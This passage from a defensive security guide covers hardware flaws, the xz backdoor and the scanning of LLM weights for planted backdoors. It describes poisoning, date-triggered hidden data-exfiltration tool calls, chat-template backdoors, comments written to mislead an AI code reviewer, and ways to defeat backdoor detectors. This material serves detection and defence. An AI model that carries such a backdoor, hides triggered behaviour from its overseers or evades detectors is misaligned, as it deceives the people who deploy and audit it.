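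Some press reports claimed more than the evidence showed. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the takeover works on all four cards with ECC on. The researchers tested the takeover with ECC on using only the A6000, because the provider of their other cards did not let them turn it on. No one has shown flips on an A100, although Lin and colleagues argue that its ECC would not stop a triple flip if one occurred.

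In new guidance summarised by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, NVIDIA advises operators to combine ECC with the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. That is too optimistic as a general rule, since two of the Toronto attacks succeeded with the IOMMU on.

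A new driver does not fix the weakness. Because NVIDIA's notice has no CVE number, a scanner cannot report the weakness, and it cannot be listed in the KEV catalog. The only way to find affected machines is to search the bill of materials for the GPU model.

For the example company, the danger is moderate. An attacker must first run a program on the GPU, and the company does not share its cards with outsiders, but a malicious package or container could still run one. ECC is worth using here despite its drawbacks because it stops the easier attacks and makes the hardest one slower and easier to notice. The company should set an alert for sudden rises in corrected errors, but not rely on the running total, which becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

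### Deliberate implants in chips

The defects described so far were accidents. A hardware backdoor is an extra circuit or part that someone adds deliberately, and it may do nothing until it receives a particular signal. Attestation doesn't detect such backdoors, because it measures firmware and settings, not circuits.

An extra part on a circuit board is the easiest kind of hardware tampering to find, because an inspector can compare the board with photographs or X-rays of a trusted one. Even so, claims of such tampering are hard to settle. In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro server boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board.

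A change inside a chip is much harder to detect. Ordinary tests check whether the chip gives correct results, which a dormant implant does not affect. Laboratories can compare a chip's power use or timing with that of a trusted sample, but normal variation between chips can hide a small implant.

The most direct way to check a chip is to grind it away layer by layer and photograph it with an electron microscope. Puschner and colleagues, at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, tried this on four chips and compared the images with design files. They found 37 of 40 deliberate differences. All three they missed were in the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. Modern GPUs have much finer features and tens of billions of transistors.

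This method also destroys the chip, and a clean result does not prove that the other chips are unaltered. If an attacker had altered one card in 100, examining ten would have just under a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of finding an altered one. The company would have to destroy about 300 cards to reach 95%. If the attacker had altered every card, examining one would be enough, but the company would need an unaltered sample for comparison or the design files, which NVIDIA does not give customers. A buyer of a few servers can do little more than inspect the boards, buy through authorised sellers and restrict the machines' network connections.

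### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

Governments face the same difficulty. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a data-centre GPU designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts who had reportedly described NVIDIA's location and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence with the summons.

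In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them, because hackers could exploit them. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption with built-in official access. Researchers found serious weaknesses in it.

The US proposals gave the regulator some basis for its suspicion, but they do not show that the H20 has a hidden function. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to include a location check. Its supporters want to detect smuggling. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply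 does not prove that the chip is farther away, because a poor connection can also cause the delay.

Unlike a remote shutdown, such a check doesn't need to give anyone control over the chip. Critics reply that buyers cannot easily confirm that a mandatory feature does only what its maker says, and that any added mechanism may have its own flaws.

The dispute soon affected trade. According to press reports in August 2025, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In December 2025, NVIDIA described optional monitoring software that can show data-centre operators where their GPUs are. The company repeated that its chips have no kill switch. The software is documented and installed by choice, unlike a hidden backdoor, but it shows that location reporting is technically feasible.

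Public evidence does not show that NVIDIA's H20 chip contains a backdoor. NVIDIA denies that it does, but outsiders cannot verify the denial because they have no practical way to examine the whole chip. NVIDIA has a strong commercial reason not to include a backdoor, since its discovery would damage sales everywhere.

### What the example company should verify

When GPU servers arrive, the company should keep them off the main network until someone has completed these checks.

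1. Compare the serial numbers and visible parts with the order and the maker's documents, including a hardware bill of materials if there is one.
2. Read every version in the first table, install current firmware from the makers' sites and change the management controller's password.
3. Turn on ECC and the IOMMU, restart, and confirm that both are active.
4. Record the TPM measurements, and verify GPU attestation on cards that support it.
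5. Enter the GPU model, memory type and firmware versions in the bill of materials.

At each update, an engineer should read the whole bulletin, because a fix may depend on a setting. After the restart, the engineer should confirm the running version and check that the update has not changed the ECC, IOMMU or toolkit settings. If the firmware changed, the TPM measurements will change too. The company should approve the new values only if they match the maker's or appear on every identical server, and should investigate any change it cannot trace to an update. It should also search for later CVEs in the same component, in case the first fix was incomplete.

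On a rented cloud machine, the company usually cannot read the host's firmware or reach its management controller. It should ask the provider the same questions it would ask about any hosted service, and also take these steps.

- Ask which versions of the controller firmware and Container Toolkit the provider runs.
- Ask whether other customers can use the same physical GPU, and pay for a dedicated one if the data is sensitive.
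- Check the ECC status with `nvidia-smi`. If ECC is off and the provider won't enable it, choose a GPU on which researchers have found no bit flips.
- For confidential work, rent a machine that supports attestation of both the virtual machine and the GPU. Send the model and its keys only after both checks succeed.

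## Searching code and model weights for implanted backdoors

The example company's checks so far can find a backdoor if someone has already recorded it, if an attacker changed a file after its publisher signed or hashed it, or if it is code inside a model file. They miss a backdoor that a trusted maintainer adds before release or that a model learns in training. To find either kind, the company has to examine the code or the model itself, without a public record to compare it to.

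### The xz backdoor of 2024

xz is a set of compression tools that almost every Linux system includes. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and gained the right to publish releases. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, puts the effort at about two years of social engineering.

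Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) identifies two malicious releases of xz, 5.6.0 from late February 2024 and 5.6.1 from 9 March. Andres Freund, the engineer who discovered the backdoor, explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that the attacker had split it between two places. Most of the harmful code was in the public repository, inside two compressed files that looked like test data. The line that activated it was only in the release archive, the package of source code that Linux distributions download and compile.

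1. When a distribution prepared to compile xz, the extra line started a hidden script.
2. The script checked that it was running on 64-bit x86 Linux, with the usual compiler, as part of a Debian or Red Hat-style package build. Otherwise it did nothing.
3. It unpacked the harmful code from the test files and built it into liblzma, the xz library.
4. On Debian and several other distributions, the OpenSSH remote-login server loaded that library. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but the distributions had modified it to use a systemd library that does.
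5. Inside OpenSSH, the code replaced a function that checks a user's key at login. Freund had not fully analysed the replacement, but thought it probably let the attacker in without a valid login.

Freund found the backdoor by accident, after noticing that SSH logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to liblzma and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then, few distributions had adopted the malicious releases outside pre-release versions.

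For about five weeks after the release of XZ Utils 5.6.0, vulnerability scanners had no record of the backdoor and would have reported nothing for either affected version. An operator who updated from 5.6.0 to 5.6.1 would have received an improved copy of the backdoor, which the attacker had changed to stop the memory errors. Once Red Hat had assigned CVE-2024-3094, a scanner could identify both versions by number. It could still miss an affected server if the bill of materials left out liblzma, which OpenSSH's own source code doesn't mention. It could also flag copies without the backdoor, because the hidden script skipped many kinds of build. Vegard Nossum therefore wrote a script to check the installed file itself.

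The backdoored archives would have passed a signature check. In a discussion of Freund's report, Liguori (2024) pointed out that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key and could have altered older archives too. Delalande (2024) noted that the same person had been involved in a recent series of Linux kernel patches, and hoped others would examine it closely. After finding one implant, investigators need to review everything else its author contributed, and a version scan can't help with that.

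### Looking for unknown implants in code

The comparison with public source that works for Python packages would also have found the extra line in xz. It is harder for C programs because their release archives often contain generated build files, so many differences are normal. A reviewer should regenerate those files and compare the results, or compile directly from the repository. Compiling xz from its repository would have left the harmful test files inactive.

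Comparing a release package with its public source repository finds only what the attacker left out of the repository. The xz test files were identical in both, and a future attacker could put the whole implant in the repository.

Analysts can also run the package on an isolated machine and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and where it tries to connect. They then compare the record with one from the previous version. This works well against malware that steals passwords as soon as it starts, as the LiteLLM malware did. The xz backdoor was harder to detect this way. It ran only when a program started under the OpenSSH server's usual name and with certain settings, and it stayed inactive under some debugging tools. It also waited for the attacker to connect, so analysts would have seen no suspicious outgoing traffic.

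However, the backdoor made logins take 2.7 times as long. An automated test that timed a login before and after each update could have raised an alarm even if nobody knew about the implant. The company can easily time the main operations of its gateway and database connector too. Most slowdowns will have innocent causes, but a large one with no explanation in the release notes deserves investigation.

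Human reviewers can look for features that legitimate code rarely has. One is test files that no test uses, like the two that contained the backdoor code in xz 5.6.0. Others are build scripts that decode data and run the result, and code that checks for a debugger. Reviewing one package this way takes hours, and a company's deployment may contain thousands.

An AI model can read every change in a release, which few companies could pay people to do. It should have tools to unpack compressed files and trace where the program uses them, because a reviewer that reads only text would see the xz payload as meaningless data. An attacker can also write comments to mislead the model. The company should use the model's warnings to choose what people examine, but should not treat a clean result as approval.

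Detection rates for any of these methods can be misleading because researchers usually measure them on collections of known malware, which include only samples that somebody caught. A tool can score highly on such a collection and still miss an implant that a patient insider has designed to look like ordinary maintenance.

The company can't review everything, so it should start with the code that has the most access. In the example, it would review LiteLLM first, because it holds the model keys, and then the database connector, vLLM and the servers' login software.

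### Triggers and hidden behaviours in model weights

A backdoor in model weights consists of a trigger and the hidden behaviour it activates. The model draws its replies from its usual distribution unless the trigger is present, in which case it draws them from one the attacker chose.

A trigger can be a rare phrase, a customer's name or a future date, according to the security firm ProjectDiscovery, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*. The hidden behaviour can be a fixed sentence, insecure program code or a secret call to an outside tool. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned on pairs of almost identical conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the system date was in 2026 and the agent made an extra call that sent data out.

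An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned documents to the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. Developers therefore can't rely on a large training set to dilute the poison, at least for models in this size range. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data survived later training on clean data in agents built on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

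Someone who redistributes a model can also change it directly. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has edited the weights to stop the model refusing requests. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues point out that the same edit could hide a backdoor. An attacker may not need to edit the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in the chat template, the small program that formats a conversation before the model receives it.

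In October 2026, the security company Pillar Security announced BadEngram, a new backdoor in open-weight language models. The Datatech Times article *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) was drafted from the company's own announcement, so it is weak evidence of how well the attack works or whether anyone has used it.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The most direct way to prove that a model has a backdoor is to find its trigger and set it off. Guessing the trigger is impractical because there are too many possibilities. A model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (the units of text it processes) has about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years.

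In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples especially well and will often repeat them. Their scanner uses this to narrow the search in four steps.

1. **Make the model leak.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues with text that often resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
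2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that occur most often, since one of them may contain the trigger.
3. **Score each candidate.** It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and calculates L = γA + δH + ζD, where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A measures how much attention the model pays to the fragment while it processes the question. H measures how varied the reply is, and D how likely the model's usual reply remains. A real trigger tends to lower all three, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L.
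4. **Try the candidates.** It compares the model's replies with and without each one. A large enough change means that the model is backdoored.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which it had made itself. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and all the triggers were fixed phrases. In 41 models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these models. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

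The false-alarm result offers limited reassurance because it comes from only 13 clean models. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³).

The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance, but its last step needs a suitable measure of change. The researchers used text similarity for the fixed sentence and a code-security tool for the insecure code. A secret tool call would need another measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and has not been tried on models that handle images or sound.

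Part of a backdoor's trigger is often enough to activate the hidden behaviour, so a scanner does not need to recover the exact phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers.

BAIT, from a team led by Purdue University, searches for the hidden reply instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to ordinary questions. If the model then continues with the same sentence for almost every question, BAIT treats that sentence as the attacker's. It won both language-model detection rounds in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, with a perfect score. In Microsoft's tests, however, it detected only 43% to 92% of the backdoored models in three of the model families.

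Triggers that depend on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal workings. They gave their method a large advantage by specifying the hidden behaviour in advance. It worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A scan that doesn't find a backdoor's exact trigger can still show an investigator what to try next. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The paper's method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them activated the backdoor.

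### Reading the weights without running the model

Some methods examine only the weights, which is faster and avoids running a suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses a fine-tuned model, the trusted base model it came from and about five clean fine-tunes of that base.

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what the fine-tuning changed.
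2. For each token *t* in the vocabulary, calculate a score *s* for how strongly the changes in the early layers act on it.
3. Do the same for the clean fine-tunes, and find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores for that token.
4. Rank the tokens by (*s* − μ)/σ. The top one is the best guess at part of the trigger.

The third step is essential because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to change in similar ways, and the method recovered nothing without it. When the step was included, the top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two models of roughly 360 million parameters. For example, the method returned "ledger" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:". It flagged none of six clean models.

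Khilar then showed that an attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method by adding a penalty for a high score during training. The method failed on both models trained this way, at every penalty strength, and the backdoor worked as well as before. The method also can't check the example company's Qwen-7B, because there is no earlier trusted version to subtract. It would be more useful if the company later downloaded someone else's fine-tune of that model.

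Weight-based methods have also become less accurate as models have grown. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises several years of TrojAI competitions that measured this decline. Weight analysis did best on small models when the detector had similar models for comparison. Reconstructing the trigger took more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach overall.

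The programme scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores for methods based on trigger reconstruction ranged from 0.61 to 1.00, depending on the team and the task.

Four detectors had perfect scores in the language-model round, but the organisers had accepted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they later tested those four on less reliable backdoors, the worst did roughly as well as guessing. This is a serious weakness, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time. However, the test used only 12 models, and in an earlier round on question answering, most detectors lost very little accuracy on less reliable backdoors.

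Clean models also caused false alarms. A model can learn a shortcut by accident, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may mistake it for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" Trojans. They can be worth fixing because an attacker could exploit them, but they are not evidence of sabotage.

The table compares recent tests that counted both backdoored and clean models.

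| Test | Models | Trigger and hidden behaviour | Backdoored models identified | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Fixed phrase; fixed sentence or insecure code | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar | About 360 million parameters | Fixed phrase; agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
| Tanveer | 22 models, from a study of models up to 31.3 billion parameters | Inserted trigger; output chosen by the attacker | 4 of 5 | 17 of 17 |

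Tanveer's scanner correctly labelled the four models "backdoored". It labelled every other model "suspicious", including all the clean ones, so it could not clear any model for use.

### Examining internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier that uses them to recognise when a backdoor is active. The TrojAI evaluators built such a probe.

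1. Run the model on inputs that activate the backdoor and on inputs that don't.
2. Record the activations at one layer, and calculate the average for each group.
3. Subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction that separates the groups.
4. For a new input, measure how far its activations lie in that direction, and raise an alarm above a set threshold.

In tests on 40 models, the probes had a reported average AUC of 0.935 at the best layer. Accuracy usually levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers. Accuracy depended mainly on where the hidden reply appeared in the training examples. The average AUC was 0.998 when the reply always came straight after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

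A defender normally has no triggered examples from which to build a probe. Researchers at Anthropic instead built one from pairs of general questions and answers unrelated to the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an AUC above 0.99 for this probe. The test models were deliberately built "sleeper agents", so a backdoor designed to evade probes could be much harder to detect.

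A probe can't show that a model is free of backdoors before release, because it responds only while a backdoor is active. If none of the company's test prompts contains the trigger, the probe has nothing to detect. It is more useful for monitoring the system once it is running.

Detecting a backdoor doesn't provide a way to switch it off. Harabor and colleagues tried to suppress the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by pushing the models' activations along a probe's direction, but this worked no better than pushing them in random directions. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, helps to explain why. It studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger caused a switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain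 other features stopped it.

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. In Anthropic's experiments, backdoors survived it, and training against harmful prompts sometimes taught the model to hide the behaviour better. More specialised methods have reduced the risk in tests, but Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved. If the example company confirms a backdoor, it should replace the model.

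### Testing the model's behaviour

Standard evaluations rarely detect backdoors, because a backdoored model responds normally to ordinary questions. The company can improve detection by testing likely triggers and monitoring more than the text of the model's replies.

1. **Vary the date.** Ask the same few questions with a different system date each time. Covering every day for ten years takes about 3,650 runs per question, which is practical for a model on the company's own servers.
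2. **Try likely phrases.** Include the company's name, its products, its main customers and words that suggest the model is in real use.
3. **Record tool calls.** Give the model fake tools that carry out no real action, and check every request it makes. A hidden call may accompany a perfectly good answer.
4. **Check the code it writes.** Compare the number of security flaws with and without each possible trigger.
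5. **Use the production set-up.** Run the tests with the same chat template, settings and type of GPU as the live system.

The last step matters because the trigger may not be in the prompt. *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) describes a model that behaves well on the auditor's machine but badly on a different type of hardware.

These tests need few resources and could find a backdoor that was carelessly hidden or that has a simple date trigger. They would probably miss a trigger that is an arbitrary phrase, so the company should combine them with a scan like Microsoft's, which Bullwinkel and colleagues tested on a range of model sizes that includes Qwen-7B's. The company can then update the model's record, replacing "not examined" beside behaviour learned in training with the tests it ran, the types of trigger it tried and the results.

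### The 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors

Better detectors will not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that someone hired to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal.

"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. For any test that finishes in a reasonable time,

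|P(alarm given a backdoored model) − P(alarm given a clean model)| ≤ ε,

where ε becomes negligible as the attacker's secret key gets longer. A test that flagged 90% of these backdoored models would therefore also flag about 90% of clean ones.

The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the defender can see. In the black-box version, the defender can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input, and the model misbehaves only if the signature is valid. Finding such an input without the secret key would mean forging a signature. The proof works for any model and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. But a defender who has the model's files may notice the added check.

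In the "white-box" version, the defender sees everything, including the weights and training data. The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. This proof covers a narrower class of models, two-layer networks whose first layer consists of random features, and needs stronger assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are. Khilar cites later work that extends white-box results to some image-recognition models and deeper networks. For one class of deep networks, even a defender with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor.

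The paper concludes that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is correct as a claim about every possible backdoor, but detectors may still catch the backdoors attackers actually plant, and the theorem leaves defenders several options.

- **Detecting poisoned models.** The proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights or controls the training. Someone who can only add documents to the training data has less control. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that a backdoor simple enough for a model to learn from examples is also simple enough for a defender to reconstruct.
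- **Controlling the training.** A client who chooses the random numbers, or repeats the training independently, takes away what the white-box attacker needs. This is practical for a small classifier, but not for a company that downloads a language model.
- **Repairing without detecting.** Reese and colleagues credit other work by Goldwasser and co-authors with evidence that reducing a backdoor's effect may be practical even where perfect detection is not.
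- **Limiting the damage.** The theorem concerns detection only. A backdoored model still can't read a database that it has no permission to open.

### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

Suppose one in 1,000 downloaded models has a backdoor, and a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 2% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged models, or about 4.3%, have a backdoor.

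Nobody knows what share of models have backdoors, and the 2% false-alarm rate is optimistic given how few clean models researchers have tested. If the rate were 20%, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real. A clean result is more informative. At the 2% rate, only 10 of the 97,912 models that pass have a backdoor, so the risk falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,800. That calculation applies only to the types of backdoor the detector can find 90% of the time.

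A detector is more useful when there is already reason to suspect a model. If one in ten models from an unknown uploader had a backdoor, about 83% of the detector's alarms would be correct. The cheapest way for the company to reduce its risk is therefore to get the model directly from its original developer instead of using an edited copy from a stranger.

Methods that reconstruct the trigger also let the company test the alarm. If the suspected phrase repeatedly makes the model write insecure code, the company has direct evidence of a backdoor. If the phrase has no effect, the alarm was probably false. A company that receives only a score has no phrase to test, so it must investigate further or choose another model.

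The table below shows which checks can find each type of backdoor. "Model tests" covers trigger reconstruction, activation probes and tests of behaviour.

| Backdoor | Vulnerability scan | Hashes, signatures and provenance | Comparison with the public source | Code review and behavioural analysis | Model file scan | Model tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious package uploaded with a stolen token | Once recorded | Yes, if the operator requires them | Yes | Often | No | No |
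| Code that a maintainer adds only to the release | Once recorded | No | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Code that a maintainer adds to the public source | Once recorded | No | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Code inside a pickle model file | Rarely | Only if added after signing | No | Sometimes | Often | No |
| Altered chat template or wrapper | Rarely | Only if altered after signing | Yes, if an original exists | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
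| Fixed phrase as a trigger in the weights | No | Only if added after signing | No | No | No | Often, in models of up to 14 billion parameters |
| Date, topic or context as a trigger in the weights | No | Only if added after signing | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Weights that misbehave on one type of hardware | No | Only if added after signing | No | No | No | Only on that hardware |
| Cryptographic backdoor of the white-box kind | No | Only if added after signing | No | No | No | No |
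| Extra circuit inside a chip | No | No | No | No | No | No |

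## Following defects after deployment

Many vulnerability records appear only after a system has gone live. When a new one appears, the company has to find out from its own files which running systems contain the affected component and what has happened to the defect so far.

To find which machines a defect affects, the company needs to join two lists. The bill of materials lists what each container image contains, and a deployment record lists which machines run each image. The image's digest links the two. A company that keeps only the bills of materials can tell that an image is affected, but not where it runs. To track repairs, the company needs one entry per defect, which stays open until someone has proved that the defect is fixed.

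### The states of a defect

The table follows BadHost, the flaw in the Starlette web framework (CVE-2026-48710), through eight states. The early dates come from X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* (2026).

| State | What happened with Starlette | Who updates the record |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | X41 D-Sec sent the maintainer a working demonstration on 4 February 2026 | The finder and the maintainer, in a private advisory |
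| Numbered | GitHub published the CVE record on 26 May | The CNA |
| Scored | 6.5 in the CVE record, 7 in X41 D-Sec's advisory | The CNA; the NVD or the finder may add a score |
| Fixed upstream | Starlette 1.0.1 came out on 21 May | The component's maintainer |
| Fixed in each product | LiteLLM, vLLM and the Linux distributors released their own fixes | Each product's maintainer |
| Deployed | The company replaces its running images | The company's platform team |
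| Verified | Someone shows that the attack no longer works | The company's security team |
| Reopened | LiteLLM found more places in its code that needed the same fix | LiteLLM publishes the change; the company reopens its entry |

The states don't always come in this order. Starlette's fix was available five days before the CVE record. Public records stop at the fifth state, so only the company can record whether it has deployed a fix and whether the fix works.

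Fixing a flaw in each affected product can take months and many separate releases. OSV's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026) links to eleven Red Hat updates for a single flaw in Starlette. The Linux distributor Mageia released its fix on 9 August, according to *Updated python-starlette package fixes security vulnerabilities* (2026). Starlette had released its own fix eleven weeks earlier.

### Matching the same list every day

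Suppose the company had released its system on 1 May 2026 and changed nothing afterwards. Matching the same stored bill of materials against known vulnerabilities would still have given different results over time.

| Date in 2026 | What appeared | Effect on the unchanged system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | No public record of BadHost | No finding |
| 22 May | A Python advisory for Starlette | First finding, if the scanner uses OSV |
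| 26 May | The CVE record | Scanners that rely on the CVE list can find it too |
| 22 June | Separate CVE records for LiteLLM and vLLM | Two more findings |
| 2 September | The KEV listing | A finding rated "medium" becomes urgent |

The advisory of 22 May is OSV's *PYSEC-2026-161* (2026). Other advisories come much later. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) dates from 29 June 2026 but covers a vLLM flaw with a 2025 CVE number.

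Weekly matching would be too slow for the most urgent flaws. FireCompass (2026) counted three batches of KEV additions in the week Starlette was listed, on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Starlette was one of seven flaws added on Wednesday. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives the federal deadline as 5 September for five of them and 16 September for the other two, in Starlette and LiteLLM. A company that matched its list against KEV every Tuesday would have noticed all seven on 8 September, three days after the earlier deadline.

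Daily matching takes little effort because nobody has to rebuild or rescan an image. A scheduled job updates the vulnerability databases, compares them with the stored lists and reports only what has changed since the day before. It should cover every running image and any older image the company keeps in case it has to undo an update. It should also report changes to old records, since a new fix, a corrected version range or a KEV listing can matter as much as a new flaw.

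### The Starlette flaw, from query to closure

A web request contains a path, such as `/admin`, and a Host header that names the site. Starlette joined the two into a full address and then read the path back out of it. If an attacker sent the Host header `foo?`, the address became `http://foo?/admin`. Everything after a question mark counts as a query, so the path Starlette read back was empty. A security check that used this path would treat the request as one for the public home page and let it through. But the part of Starlette that chooses which page to serve used the original path, so it returned `/admin`.

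Suppose the company matched its list only once, at release, and first hears of BadHost on 2 September. None of its engineers chose to install Starlette. Anyscale's *Security Advisory* (2026) explains that Ray, vLLM, LiteLLM and most MCP servers bring it in as a transitive dependency. The query therefore has to search for Starlette itself:

```sql
SELECT d.host, d.service, b.image_digest, b.version, b.required_by
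FROM bom_components AS b
JOIN deployments AS d ON d.image_digest = b.image_digest
WHERE b.package = 'pkg:pypi/starlette'
  AND version_before(b.version, '1.0.1');
```

Here `version_before` is a function that compares version numbers instead of text. The query returns four running images.

| Image | Why it contains Starlette | Who can reach it | Order of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old gateway on a test server | LiteLLM | Engineers | Switch off immediately |
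| Gateway | LiteLLM | All staff | First |
| Database connector | Its MCP library | The service that runs the model's tool calls | Second |
| Inference server | vLLM and Ray | The gateway | Third |

The query can't cover the hosted web-search service, so the company has to ask its provider. It also misses copies from a Linux distributor, which have a different package URL and need the distributor's own version rule. For example, Debian's *CVE-2026-48710* lists version 0.26.1-1+deb12u1 as fixed, although 0.26.1 is far below 1.0.1.

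The gateway takes priority over the connector because every staff computer can reach it and it holds the model keys. LiteLLM's *Authentication Bypass via Host Header Injection* states that a gateway on a private network is not open to remote attack. OSTIF is stricter and says any internal service that a workstation can reach is probably exposed. The company already treats staff access as exposure, so it should follow OSTIF.

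The three products also have three CVE numbers and very different scores.

| Product | CVE number | Fixed in | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlette | CVE-2026-48710 | 1.0.1 | 6.5 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-48746 | 0.22.0 | 9.1 |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-49468 | 1.84.0 | 9.5 |

The vLLM score comes from Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) and the LiteLLM score from OSV's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026), which uses a newer version of CVSS. The scores differ because a wrong path does little harm inside a library but can give access to the management functions in a gateway. Of the three CVE numbers, CISA's batch of 2 September included only Starlette's. The company should therefore link all three in one entry, so that news about any of them reaches the same person.

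According to CISA's assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-49468*, attackers can automate the attack on LiteLLM and gain total control. The company therefore allows three days to repair the gateway, though the federal deadline for Starlette was 14 days. The repair takes four steps.

1. **Save the logs and filter requests.** Put a proxy such as nginx in front of the gateway to reject malformed Host headers. LiteLLM warns that some proxy settings pass the header through unchanged, so the company has to test its own.
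2. **Choose the versions.** Starlette must be 1.0.1 or later. If the installed FastAPI, a framework built on Starlette, doesn't allow that version, upgrade FastAPI as well. LiteLLM 1.84.0 fixed the reported flaw, but its developers then checked the rest of the gateway and fixed similar code in 1.84.3, 1.85.2 and 1.86.2. A company that had closed its entry at 1.84.0 should reopen it.
3. **Rebuild and replace every image.** Upgrading the package on the host does not change the copies inside containers. Anyscale also warns that a service that adds servers automatically will keep starting vulnerable ones until someone deploys the new image.
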